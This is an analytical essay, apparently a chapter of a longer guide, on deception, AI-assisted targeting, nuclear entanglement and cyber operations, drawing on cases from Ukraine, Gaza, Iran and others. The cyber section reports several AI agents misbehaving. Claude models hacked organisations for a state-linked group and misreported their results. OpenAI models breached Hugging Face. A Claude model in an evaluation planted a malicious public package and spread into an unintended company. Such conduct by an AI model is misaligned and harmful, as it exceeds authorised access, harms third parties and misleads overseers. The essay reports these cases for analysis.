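The second reason would apply even if every report were true. Many pictures of the battlefield can fit the same reports, and a computer has to work out which ones do. Suppose one report implies that object 12 is a decoy, or object 40 moved last night, or Belmar jammed the radar. Another report links three other possibilities. A picture is acceptable only if it fits every report. With 500 objects that could each be real or fake, there are 2^500 combinations, a number with 151 digits.

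New reports rule out some of these pictures, but each also adds a condition for the computer to check. Geist argues that the demand for computing can grow faster than anyone can supply it. An attack on mobile launchers also needs an answer within minutes.

But a large number of possibilities does not prove that a problem is hard. Suppose a satellite photographs 100 launchers twice and Arvia wants to match each vehicle in the first picture with one in the second. There are about 10^158 ways to match them, yet standard methods find the best one quickly. The general problem becomes hard with three pictures if the score for a match depends on all three positions together. To apply Geist's argument to a particular system, an analyst would need to know which kind of problem it has to solve.

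The last part of the argument is that AI helps the hider. Geist imagines "fog-of-war machines", automated deception planners that could combine decoys, false signals, poisoned data and objects designed to fool classifiers. The techniques that might find a submarine could also help its crew avoid detection. Geist uses "engineered multistability" to mean arranging the evidence so that it supports several reasonable interpretations and the enemy cannot quickly confirm any of them.

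Geist and Blumenthal also explain why deception does not already dominate war. Armed forces usually planned it haphazardly. Britain persuaded Germany to expect the 1944 invasion at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy, but its deception planners worked "much in the manner of college students perpetrating a hoax", according to a study they quote. Commanders often preferred to put the effort into fighting, because a deception the enemy sees through is worse than useless. AI could make good deception easier and more routine.

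That is plausible, but the case rests more on reasoning and history than on measured contests between hiders and finders. A later RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026), advises the US armed forces to look for uses of AI that exploit deception, but it is not independent support, because RAND's *Edward Geist* page lists it among Geist's own publications. Fetter and Sankaran are more cautious, expecting that the same group of new technologies could expose nuclear forces or give them new ways to deceive.

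### Hard in the worst case, perhaps easy on the day

Lin admires the book but argues that the computing difficulty it describes applies to the worst possible battlefield. Many ordinary battlefields may be manageable, and a designer who understands the problem well might be able to show that a commander will never meet the worst case.

This is a good objection to any claim that computers can never find hidden forces. It is weaker when the hider can influence which case the commander meets. Geist and Blumenthal suggest that a deception planner could look for situations where the finder's shortcuts fail. But Belmar would probably not bother to create a mathematically difficult battlefield, since ambiguous data would be easier to produce and just as damaging.

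Lin's other qualification is that an approximate answer may be good enough and far quicker to compute. For some problems, a method can guarantee a result within a certain factor of the best one. Suppose Arvia wants to hide cameras at road junctions so that every stretch of road has a camera at at least one end. Finding the smallest number of cameras is hard in general, but a simple method never uses more than twice that number.

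An approximation's usefulness depends on its purpose. A guarantee of finding half of Belmar's launchers would not help in a disarming strike, but it would meet the lower end of the standard that American planners set in 1985 for limiting damage from Soviet mobile missiles. Lin also warns that the guarantee holds only if the designer's assumptions are right, and deceivers work largely by making those assumptions false.

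### What the mathematics of 2026 changes

Finding a picture that fits every report is a version of a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task in 3-SAT is to determine whether any set of true-or-false answers satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition offers three possibilities and at least one must hold. To help estimate the probability that a real launcher is in a particular wood, Arvia may also want to count how many of the pictures that fit the reports put one there. Counting solutions is generally harder than finding one, and Selman, Gomes and Williams (2017), in *Scaling-up AI Systems*, put probabilistic reasoning in this harder class.

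Computer scientists make several claims about how hard such problems are, and the best known is that P does not equal NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP.

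The stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for some constant *c* above zero, every method for solving 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of true-or-false variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time is about 2^(*n* log log *n* ÷ √log *n*), ignoring constants and smaller factors. For any *c* above zero, that exponent falls below *cn* once *n* is large enough. Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog about the theory of computing. The algorithm also counts solutions, so it is relevant to the probability question too.

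The new algorithm leaves Geist's central claim mostly intact. In the radio interview, Geist called reasoning under uncertainty "computationally intractable", and Lin's account of the book is similarly general. In computer science, "intractable" usually means that no polynomial-time method handles every case. Geist's claim in that sense depends on P not equalling NP, and the new algorithm does not refute that assumption because it is still far slower than polynomial. A more exact claim about how fast the computing time must grow would need to be rechecked if it relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but refuting the hypothesis does not by itself make the claim false.

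The algorithm will not help anyone find a launcher. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that it tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses, while the observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the method that practical 3-SAT programs already use. The algorithm also gives nothing new for some other hard problems, including finding the shortest route in the travelling salesman problem.

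Another result from the same month makes Lin's point about approximation more precise. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture with a computer-checked proof. Together with earlier work, the proof implies that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a result noticeably better than twice the minimum in the camera problem, unless P equals NP. Arvia could still do much better than that on Belmar's actual roads.

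P versus NP remains open. Proving that the two classes differ requires ruling out every possible fast method, including ones nobody has thought of. Fortnow wrote in *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016) that the field lacked the tools to prove strong limits of this kind without unproven assumptions, and he thinks none of the new results brings an answer closer.

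Most experts still expect P and NP to differ, but such expectations deserve somewhat less trust than they did a year ago. Bill Gasarch had believed four prominent conjectures about hard problems. AI systems refuted three of them and proved the fourth, as he recounts in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Fortnow. Researchers' long failure to find faster methods had supported the three refuted conjectures, and it is also part of the case that P and NP differ. That case has further support that the others lacked, because a fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for every problem in NP.

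Neither answer would settle whether Arvia can find Belmar's launchers. A proof that P differs from NP would concern worst cases, while a proof that they are equal might rely on a method as impractical as OpenAI's. Fortnow also says that machine learning and other methods already work so well that the world is running out of practical problems for which it still needs P to equal NP. A government should therefore not count on computational difficulty to hide its weapons. The bad data Geist describes offers better protection, and none of these results weakens it.

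### When deception prevents a war and when it helps to start one

Deception improves stability most when it protects weapons meant for retaliation. If Arvia has 175 weapons, Belmar's better decoys raise the number of surviving launchers from five to 60. Belmar can then take the risk of waiting when it receives a doubtful warning. If Horowitz is right that secure forces reduce the temptation to use AI dangerously, Belmar would also have less reason to automate.

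Launchers that would survive an attack deter Arvia only if it expects them to survive. Suppose Arvia finds 100 dummies and takes them for Belmar's whole force, while the real launchers sit in tunnels. Arvia might attack with confidence, destroy the dummies and then suffer retaliation from all 100 launchers. The deception would have protected the launchers but failed to prevent the war. Belmar would do better to let Arvia learn that Belmar has hundreds of good decoys, while keeping secret which objects they are.

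Good decoys also make it harder to show restraint. Suppose Belmar wants to end a crisis and sends its launchers back to their garrisons, where Arvia's satellites can see them. Before looking, Arvia thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Belmar is standing down. It expects to see full garrisons 90 per cent of the time if Belmar is standing down and 5 per cent of the time if it is not, so seeing them raises its estimate to about 95 per cent. If Belmar has dummy launchers that raise the second figure from 5 to 60 per cent, seeing full garrisons raises Arvia's estimate only to 60 per cent. Belmar's gesture then loses most of its value as a signal, even if Belmar is not using the dummies.

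The same dummies could hide preparations for an attack, with the real launchers already in the forest. Arvia would then have reason to worry whether the garrisons looked full or empty. Geist and Blumenthal expect "a more jittery world", in which even honest efforts at openness fail because each side suspects a staged display. Engineered multistability, which arranges evidence to support several interpretations, seems especially risky around Belmar's missile bases because one of those interpretations may be that Belmar is about to fire.

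Decoys and disguises can also draw fire onto the wrong targets. Disguising launchers as timber lorries puts real timber lorries at risk. A dummy anti-aircraft battery beside Belmar's dual-use radar might attract a conventional bomb to the place where a near miss would be most dangerous. In a nuclear attack, Arvia might fire at all 415 targets instead of 175 if it had enough weapons. Belmar's better decoys would then save no launchers, and the extra strikes might kill many more people.

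Some of these risks are smaller if Belmar hides only where its weapons are and leaves its general level of readiness visible. That is difficult, because an observer judges readiness partly by where the launchers are. Putting false data in an opponent's early-warning system is much harder to justify, because it affects the opponent's judgement of whether an attack has begun. Geist thinks faking a nuclear attack remains difficult for now because of how governments confirm one.

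Belmar may also trust its own deception too much, because it has to guess how Arvia's sensors work. Decoys that fool every classifier Belmar owns may still fail against one it has never seen. This weakens the advantage Lin argues the hider has, which is that it knows its own forces and can test countermeasures in its own simulators, while the attacker has to guess. An adversarial pattern is especially risky because, if all 100 launchers carry the same one, a single software update in Arvia could expose them all.

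Belmar's learning margin is narrow because it gets little reliable feedback. If Arvia sees through the decoys, it has good reason to keep quiet and go on photographing them. Belmar could therefore see no sign of trouble for years, whether or not the deception was working. A spy in Arvia might reveal the truth in time, much as spies seem to have shown the Soviet Union how exposed its submarines were. Otherwise, Belmar might find out only when Arvia attacked without hitting any of the decoys.

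## Step five: assess the risk in a conventional war

Ukrainian and Russian units fight each other every day, so they usually learn within weeks or months whether their decoys work, while Belmar might wait decades. Armies in a conventional war can therefore survive many sensing errors, but they have less room for error when a strike hits something the opponent also needs for nuclear war.

### Hiding and finding in Ukraine

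Small drones watch much of the front line in Ukraine and either direct artillery at the targets they find or carry explosives to them. By early 2025 they accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment, according to Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute.

Ukraine received its first HIMARS, an American truck-mounted rocket launcher, in June 2022. Russian drones searched for the launchers and passed their positions to ships in the Black Sea, which fired Kalibr cruise missiles at them. Ukraine responded by building wooden decoys. At the end of August, the Washington Post reported that the decoys had drawn at least ten Kalibrs after a few weeks in the field, so the adaptation took about two months. The first well-documented loss of a real HIMARS came only in March 2024. The decoys don't fully explain this, because crews also drive away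 within minutes of firing.

Russia had less chance to learn from this exchange than Ukraine did, because a burning wooden launcher can look like a real one from a drone. An American diplomat told the Post that Russia had claimed to have destroyed more HIMARS than the United States had sent.

Russian jamming worked faster. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told the US Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, an artillery shell guided by satellite navigation, hit its targets 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it and 6 per cent six weeks later. In a Ukrainian assessment obtained by the Post, the rate fell more slowly, over several months, to a similar level of below 10 per cent.

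Jamming also cuts the radio link between a small drone and its pilot. Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's explosive drones failed to reach their targets, partly for this reason. Russia began flying some drones on long fibre-optic cables in 2024, and Ukraine copied the idea within months. Ukrainian companies wrote software that keeps a drone on course after it loses its signal. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that such software raised the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

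Software that has to find the target by itself does much worse. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone developer, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. The figures are compatible because Bondar's drones mostly follow a target that a person has already picked.

Russia's best-known countermeasure was to cover the wings of its bombers with car tyres. Ukrainian drones first reached the bomber base at Engels in December 2022, and satellite images showed tyres on bombers there by the following September. A year later Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. No public figures show how many bombers this saved. Tyres would do little against a drone whose pilot can see the aircraft on a screen.

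### Why both armies could learn, and what it cost

An army can recognise some failures after few attempts. Suppose a battery believes that its shells hit 70 per cent of the time, but it fires ten and sees at most two hits. If the hit rate were still 70 per cent, a result this poor would happen only about once in 600 batches of ten. The battery can stop wasting shells that afternoon, although engineers may need months to find a remedy.

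Both sides in Ukraine can learn from combat because their units fight often enough to compare results, drones film many of the strikes, and most losses can be replaced. RUSI estimated in 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. No state could learn about its missile submarines through repeated losses like these.

Lessons from the war also go out of date quickly. Ukrainian gunners' early record of Excalibur's performance was accurate when they compiled it but badly misleading soon afterwards. A commander who joined the war with last season's data would be wrong, and might be more confident than one with no data.

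An error that an army recovers from can still kill civilians. The UN's human rights monitors in Ukraine counted at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025. Better sensing protects civilians only if the attacker wants to spare them, and many of these deaths had nothing to do with poor sensing. A UN commission of inquiry concluded in May 2025 that Russian drone operators around Kherson had deliberately attacked civilians they could see on camera.

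### What is known about AI targeting in Gaza

The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses software called the Gospel, which helps analysts produce targets quickly. These targets have included many buildings in Gaza. The military disputes much of what journalists have reported about a second system, Lavender.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 published accounts from six unnamed intelligence officers, who said Lavender had scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants and had marked as many as 37,000 people. They said an internal check of several hundred cases had found that about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. Some said they had spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

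If the 10 per cent rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This is not a count of wrongful deaths, because the military did not attack everyone on the list. It is also unclear how the checkers decided who was a militant, which is hard to establish for, say, a policeman or a fighter's cousin who now has the fighter's phone.

The military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently. The officers' account could still be true, since people can use a database as a target list. Their accounts are detailed and largely consistent, but the error rate and the 20-second figure remain serious allegations that outsiders cannot verify without the internal check or the strike records.

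The officers also said that early in the war, commanders had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant. If so, even a perfect classifier would have led to many civilian deaths.

### The school in Minab

The United States used AI on a larger scale when it and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Its main AI tool was Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the system helped to identify priority targets and choose weapons for them. Völkerrechtsblog reports that nearly 2,000 targets were attacked in the first four days.

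On the first day, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran counted 157 dead, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and Iranian state media have reported totals of 168 or higher. Most of the dead were children.

American databases still listed the site as military, which was years out of date. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but The New York Times (2026) found from satellite images that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Google Earth showed an outdoor play area as early as 2017. The Decoder reports that an American analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and wrote a note, but nobody planning the strike saw it because the relevant systems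 were not connected.

Officials have not blamed the missile's guidance. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission concluded the school was the intended point of impact. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and the White House rejected the mission's report.

Maven's contribution is much less certain. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) relies on former officers and people familiar with the campaign. They said the base was probably on a list that people had compiled over decades, and that reviewers would have looked at it again 24 to 48 hours before the attack. Software that compares old and new images could have found the added walls, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that check.

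Later reports give the software a larger role. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reports, says some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it. EconoTimes also says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site. This fits Albergotti's account if Maven simply passed on an entry from the old list.

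| Claim about Minab | How well supported |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | Strongly, though the government has not directly accepted responsibility |
| The target data were years out of date | Strongly, by satellite images and officials briefed on the inquiry |
| Staff expected Maven to catch old data | By unnamed officials |
| Senior officers bypassed warnings to recheck old targets | By three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
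| Maven chose the school by itself | No good evidence |

The warnings in the fourth row would make the Minab strike more than an oversight. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the sources considered the bypass a direct cause of the strike. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had also ended a programme in 2025 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack.

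According to 2024 Pentagon data reported by Air Force Times, Maven's accuracy at recognising objects was about 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. It fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are worrying for an army that hunts moving vehicles. They have little bearing on Minab, where the building was in plain view and the mistake was about who used it. The software has also had two years of changes since then.

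Lack of time is a weak explanation too. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken about 170 hours of work, which 21 people could do in one eight-hour shift. An internet search might have been enough to identify the school, which Albergotti notes appeared in Iranian business listings.

The size of the campaign still matters. American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in four weeks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). If one target record in 1,000 were as wrong as the one for Minab, the campaign would have included ten strikes like that one.

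Central Command has since worked with Palantir and the Pentagon's Maven office to make dozens of changes so that the Maven software can reassess old intelligence and flag inconsistencies, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven still cannot correct the military's main databases by itself. Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, KEYT reports, but the Pentagon had still not published them by late October.

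### How a conventional strike becomes a nuclear problem

Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Against a nuclear-armed opponent, an attacker also has to worry about whether a target supports nuclear forces. *Escalation through Entanglement*, a 2018 article by James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, describes the danger of this entanglement.

Acton's central example is American early-warning satellites, which watch for nuclear missiles but also detect conventional ones and help defences intercept them. Suppose China is firing conventional missiles at American bases during a war over Taiwan. It would have a sound military reason to attack the satellites, because more of its missiles would then get through. The same attack would also deprive Washington of part of its warning of a nuclear strike.

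Acton describes several ways such an attack could lead to nuclear use. American leaders might misread it as preparation for a nuclear attack. They might recognise it as conventional but fear that, if they waited, they would lose the sensors they needed to limit the damage from a later nuclear war. Or the side under attack might fear for the survival of its nuclear forces and threaten or use some of them first. In the second case, American leaders have understood the attack correctly, so an honest explanation from Beijing would not remove the pressure to escalate.

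Entanglement is now common. In *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Hersman, Younis and colleagues found that nearly all the American nuclear command assets named in a 2018 policy review also serve conventional forces. They expect entanglement to increase because hypersonic gliders and long-range cruise missiles can evade traditional warning radars. The United States may need ordinary surveillance drones to help warn of a nuclear attack. An opponent that shot one down might think it had destroyed only a cheap conventional aircraft, not part of the nuclear warning system.

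Sensors can also cause alarm even if no one attacks them. Hersman and colleagues give the example of North Korea, which might assume that any American surveillance aircraft in its airspace is helping to hunt its mobile launchers.

Weapons that can be used in both nuclear and conventional attacks create the same confusion. SIPRI points to Russia's Iskander launchers, which fire missiles with nuclear or conventional warheads, and to American stealth bombers that can carry nuclear bombs but can also be used to attack ships.

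### The radars of 2024

On 23 May 2024 Ukrainian drones damaged a radar station near Armavir in southern Russia. Three days later a drone attacked another near Orsk, more than 1,500 kilometres from Ukraine. Both stations belong to the network that warns Russia of incoming ballistic missiles.

Ukraine had a conventional reason for the attacks. A Ukrainian official told the Washington Post that Russia used the radars to monitor Ukrainian military activity, including drones and missiles. American officials doubted that the stations supported the war, and the Orsk radar does not face Ukraine. This disagreement matters when assessing risk because an attack with less conventional benefit looks more like an attempt to blind Russia.

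Russia temporarily lost some radar coverage to the south. It still had warning satellites and other radars, including those that watch the northern routes from the United States. It could see that no missiles were following the drones. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russian leaders could fear a nuclear attack only if they believed that the United States was using Ukraine to prepare one. Washington told Kyiv that it was concerned.

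Russia's published nuclear policy at the time, from 2020, listed an attack on critical military sites as a possible reason for nuclear use if the attack would undermine the response of Russia's nuclear forces. A Russian official could have argued that the attack at Armavir met this condition. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that it raised their alert level in response.

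In November 2024 President Putin approved a revised policy that broadened the conditions for using nuclear weapons. The old text allowed their use in response to conventional aggression that endangered the existence of the state. The new one allows it when conventional aggression critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also treats aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, and it allows nuclear use if Russia has reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border.

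The United States had just allowed Ukraine to fire American ATACMS missiles into Russia, which gave Russia a more immediate reason than Ukraine's drone raids to publish when it did. Two days later, Russia launched a new missile, Oreshnik, at the city of Dnipro. The missile can carry nuclear warheads but had none that day. Russia notified the United States about half an hour before the launch, which gave American officers a reason not to mistake it for a nuclear one.

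### The bombers of June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked several Russian air bases with 117 small drones that it had hidden in lorries and driven across Russia. Pilots steered the drones remotely, but according to the SBU, a drone that lost its signal could switch to AI and continue along a planned route. Mobile launchers are protected by being hard to find, but the drones hit bombers on the ground at their bases, so Ukraine did not have to search for them.

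Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials told Reuters that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about ten of those. Russia had been using these types of bomber to fire conventional cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, which made them an obvious target. Some of them also carry nuclear missiles and are part of Russia's deterrent.

Keith Kellogg, President Trump's envoy for Ukraine, warned that the risk was "going way up" because Ukraine had struck part of Russia's nuclear forces. The evidence visible to Russia was less alarming. Ukraine used small drones with small explosive charges, the raid was soon over, and Ukraine claimed it the same day. Russia's submarines, silos and mobile launchers remained intact. Peace talks in Istanbul went ahead the next day.

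On 4 June Putin told Trump that Russia would have to respond. On the night of 5–6 June Russia attacked Kyiv and other cities with more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles, all conventional. Its defence ministry called the attack a response to Ukrainian "terrorist acts". The attack killed people, but it resembled the attacks Russia was already making.

The two cases are good evidence that a government can absorb a strike on part of its nuclear system without panicking, but much weaker evidence about a direct war between nuclear powers. Russia knew that Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, and it would not have had that reassurance if American aircraft had hit the Armavir radar. The cases are also weaker evidence about countries with small arsenals. Losing ten bombers did not threaten Russia's ability to retaliate, but losing ten launchers might remove a large part of North Korea's.

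### Does faster targeting leave leaders too little time?

Many writers fear that AI will speed up conventional war until leaders cannot control it. Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that AI shortens the time available for de-escalation and lets each side's reactions feed the other's. Albergotti reports that Maven condenses hours or days of strike planning into minutes, which gives the claim some support.

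How long the opponent's president has to respond depends on how soon an incoming weapon will arrive and on what the president would lose by waiting, so planning a strike faster does not by itself shorten that time. Russia waited several days to respond to the bomber raid because it lost nothing by waiting that it could not replace.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 came closer to the danger. Indian missiles struck Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, later said that the armed forces had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming BrahMos missile carried a nuclear warhead. Sanaullah had political reasons to dramatise this, but the flight times make it believable. Even so, if Pakistan trusted its weapons to survive, it could wait to see whether the missile produced a nuclear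 explosion. The warning was short because the missile was fast and the distance small, and AI-assisted targeting had little to do with it.

AI Frontiers makes a similar distinction. It argues that political leaders will probably keep nuclear decisions for themselves, and it notes that nuclear weapons mostly have large targets chosen in advance, so the rapid hunt for moving vehicles in Iran is a poor model for their use. It identifies hypersonic gliders as a greater concern, since they manoeuvre around sensors and could leave leaders less than ten minutes to decide. It also notes that some of the most dangerous American options in the Cuban missile crisis came up in the first days, and that advisers later talked each other out of them.

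Fast targeting does cause a problem of its own, because attacks can accumulate before anyone notices their combined effect. Suppose Arvia attacks 500 targets a day, about the American rate in the first four days in Iran, and its software has begun to select radars that Belmar also uses for nuclear warning. If Arvia's leaders need six hours to notice the pattern and stop the strikes, their forces will hit another 125 targets first. At 50 targets a day, they would hit about 12. Belmar's leaders might see the faster campaign as a systematic effort to blind them, although nobody in Arvia had decided on one.

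The opposing argument is that better information prevents more mistakes than speed causes. In what Hersman and colleagues describe as the traditional view, good sensors help leaders tell real attacks from false alarms and give them more time to decide. Minab offers some support for this, since a routine comparison of old and new images might have saved the school. The same software could flag a radar with a nuclear role before a pilot takes off, but only if someone has recorded that role, and Belmar has good reason to keep such details secret.

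Hersman and colleagues warn that more information can also paralyse people or lead them to distrust a true report. On balance, the evidence from Ukraine suggests that leaders can slow down at the nuclear threshold if they believe their remaining forces are safe. No leader has had to do this while losing those forces by the hour, and the evidence does not suggest that they would.

### What to check before a strike

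An analyst can identify most of the danger by asking what the attack hits, what else the target supports, what the opponent can see, how soon the attacker could explain an error, and whether the opponent would believe the explanation.

| | School in Minab | Armavir radar | Russian bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attack hit | A school that databases listed as a naval base | A long-range radar | Aircraft that fired missiles at Ukraine |
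| What else the target served | No military purpose | Warning of nuclear attack | Russia's nuclear deterrent |
| What the opponent could see | Dead children and the remains of a missile | Damage to one station, with no missiles behind the drones | A short raid by small drones, with other nuclear forces intact |
| How soon an explanation could come | Within hours, though no full account followed | At once, but Russia had to believe the United States was not involved | The same day |

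An attacker should consider what the opponent knows when answering the second question, since Belmar may assume that Arvia knows what Belmar's radar is for. If Arvia's analysts can't rule out a nuclear role, it is safer to treat the radar as having one.

Answering the last question requires estimating how quickly the attacker's own staff could find out what happened. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible for Minab, according to 凤凰网, but investigators needed until at least April to explain why it happened. An opponent that had lost a warning radar might wait a few hours for an explanation, but would be unlikely to wait as long as those investigators took.

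## Step six: assess the risk in cyber operations

The victim of a missile strike usually knows within hours that it was attacked, and often by whom, but the victim of a network intrusion may know neither for months. In most disputes this uncertainty helps keep the peace, because a government has trouble retaliating against an attacker it cannot identify, but it is much more dangerous when the network belongs to a nuclear force.

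### Finding an intruder and naming the culprit

Sensing in a network mostly means reading logs, the records that computers keep of who connected and what they did. Defenders look for oddities, such as someone using an accountant's password to log in to an engineering server at 3 a.m. Most oddities are harmless, so defenders face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed attacks as a radar crew. Some apparent attacks turn out to be accidents. Georgia Tech's *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks* (2024) cites a supposed major cyberattack on a Florida water plant that was really an employee's mistake.

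Attribution means working out who was responsible for an operation. Investigators compare the malware with earlier samples and trace the computers that controlled it. These clues lead to tools and machines, but linking those to a government takes further evidence, often from spies.

An attacker can also plant clues that point to someone else, a tactic called a false flag. In February 2018, malware disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Part of its code resembled a North Korean group's tools, but researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had forged the resemblance. A government may know who was behind an attack long before it can prove this to anyone else. American officials were privately blaming Russia for the Olympics attack within about two weeks, but US prosecutors did not charge Russian officers until October 2020.

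Defenders use deception too. A honeypot is a decoy computer or account that no employee has any reason to use, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. A larger decoy network can keep the intruder busy with worthless files while the defenders watch. Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, note that both these tricks and the attacks they are meant to catch tend to fail once the other side learns of them.

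### What AI agents change

Earlier attackers used AI for individual tasks such as writing code or deceptive emails, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). But in November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude models to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Claude did most of the work while people approved the main steps, though it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

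In July 2026, AI agents carried out an entire intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. The agents broke in on 11 July, and the company shut them out two days later, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Over the weekend, the agents took many thousands of actions from temporary computers and moved through several internal systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with much of the defence. A language model that sorts security alerts connected the signals that exposed the break-in. Other AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events and separated real damage from decoy activity in hours instead of the usual days. The safety filters on the first models the company tried had blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to a model it could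 run on its own machines.

Hugging Face has far more AI expertise than most victims. A water company with two IT staff might have noticed nothing that weekend.

AI also finds flaws in software. In August 2025, automated systems in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The same capability helps an attacker who finds a flaw first. Defenders have to install the patch on every machine, because a single unpatched machine may be enough for an attacker.

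AI agents help attackers most when any victim will do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes an incident in which a Claude model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Even if each target had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being vulnerable, at least one of 9,000 almost certainly would be. An attacker that wants to break into one particular missile-warning network doesn't have this advantage.

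### What a defender can and cannot repair

Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Discovery can ruin an attacker's investment. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

A victim can't take back stolen information, but some of it loses its value quickly. A password is useless once its owner changes it, and the position of one of Belmar's launchers at noon may be useless by evening. A map of every tunnel where Belmar hides its launchers would help Arvia until Belmar dug new tunnels.

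Malware may also spread beyond the defender's reach, as NotPetya did. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a Claude model uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company the model had not known existed, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. Removing the package did not help the machines that had already run it.

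The hardest case is an undetected intruder. Suppose Belmar's engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that someone is inside a network, and they run a search that would find 70 per cent of intruders. If they find nothing, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. That may be low enough for a payroll system, but it is worrying for a network that carries launch orders. Repeating the search with the same tools adds little if the intruder knows how to avoid them. Rebuilding the network from trusted copies would be more reliable, but Belmar may not dare to switch it off during a crisis.

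Ordinary networks therefore have a wide learning margin for errors that people notice. But two of the three organisations in Anthropic's report had not noticed anything until the company contacted them, and would not otherwise have learned anything.

### Why hacking has rarely led to war

Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, writing for the Cato Institute in 2019, examined data on cyber actions from 2000 to 2016. They found few aggressive attacks that sought a decisive effect. Attacks neither led to further attacks nor deterred them.

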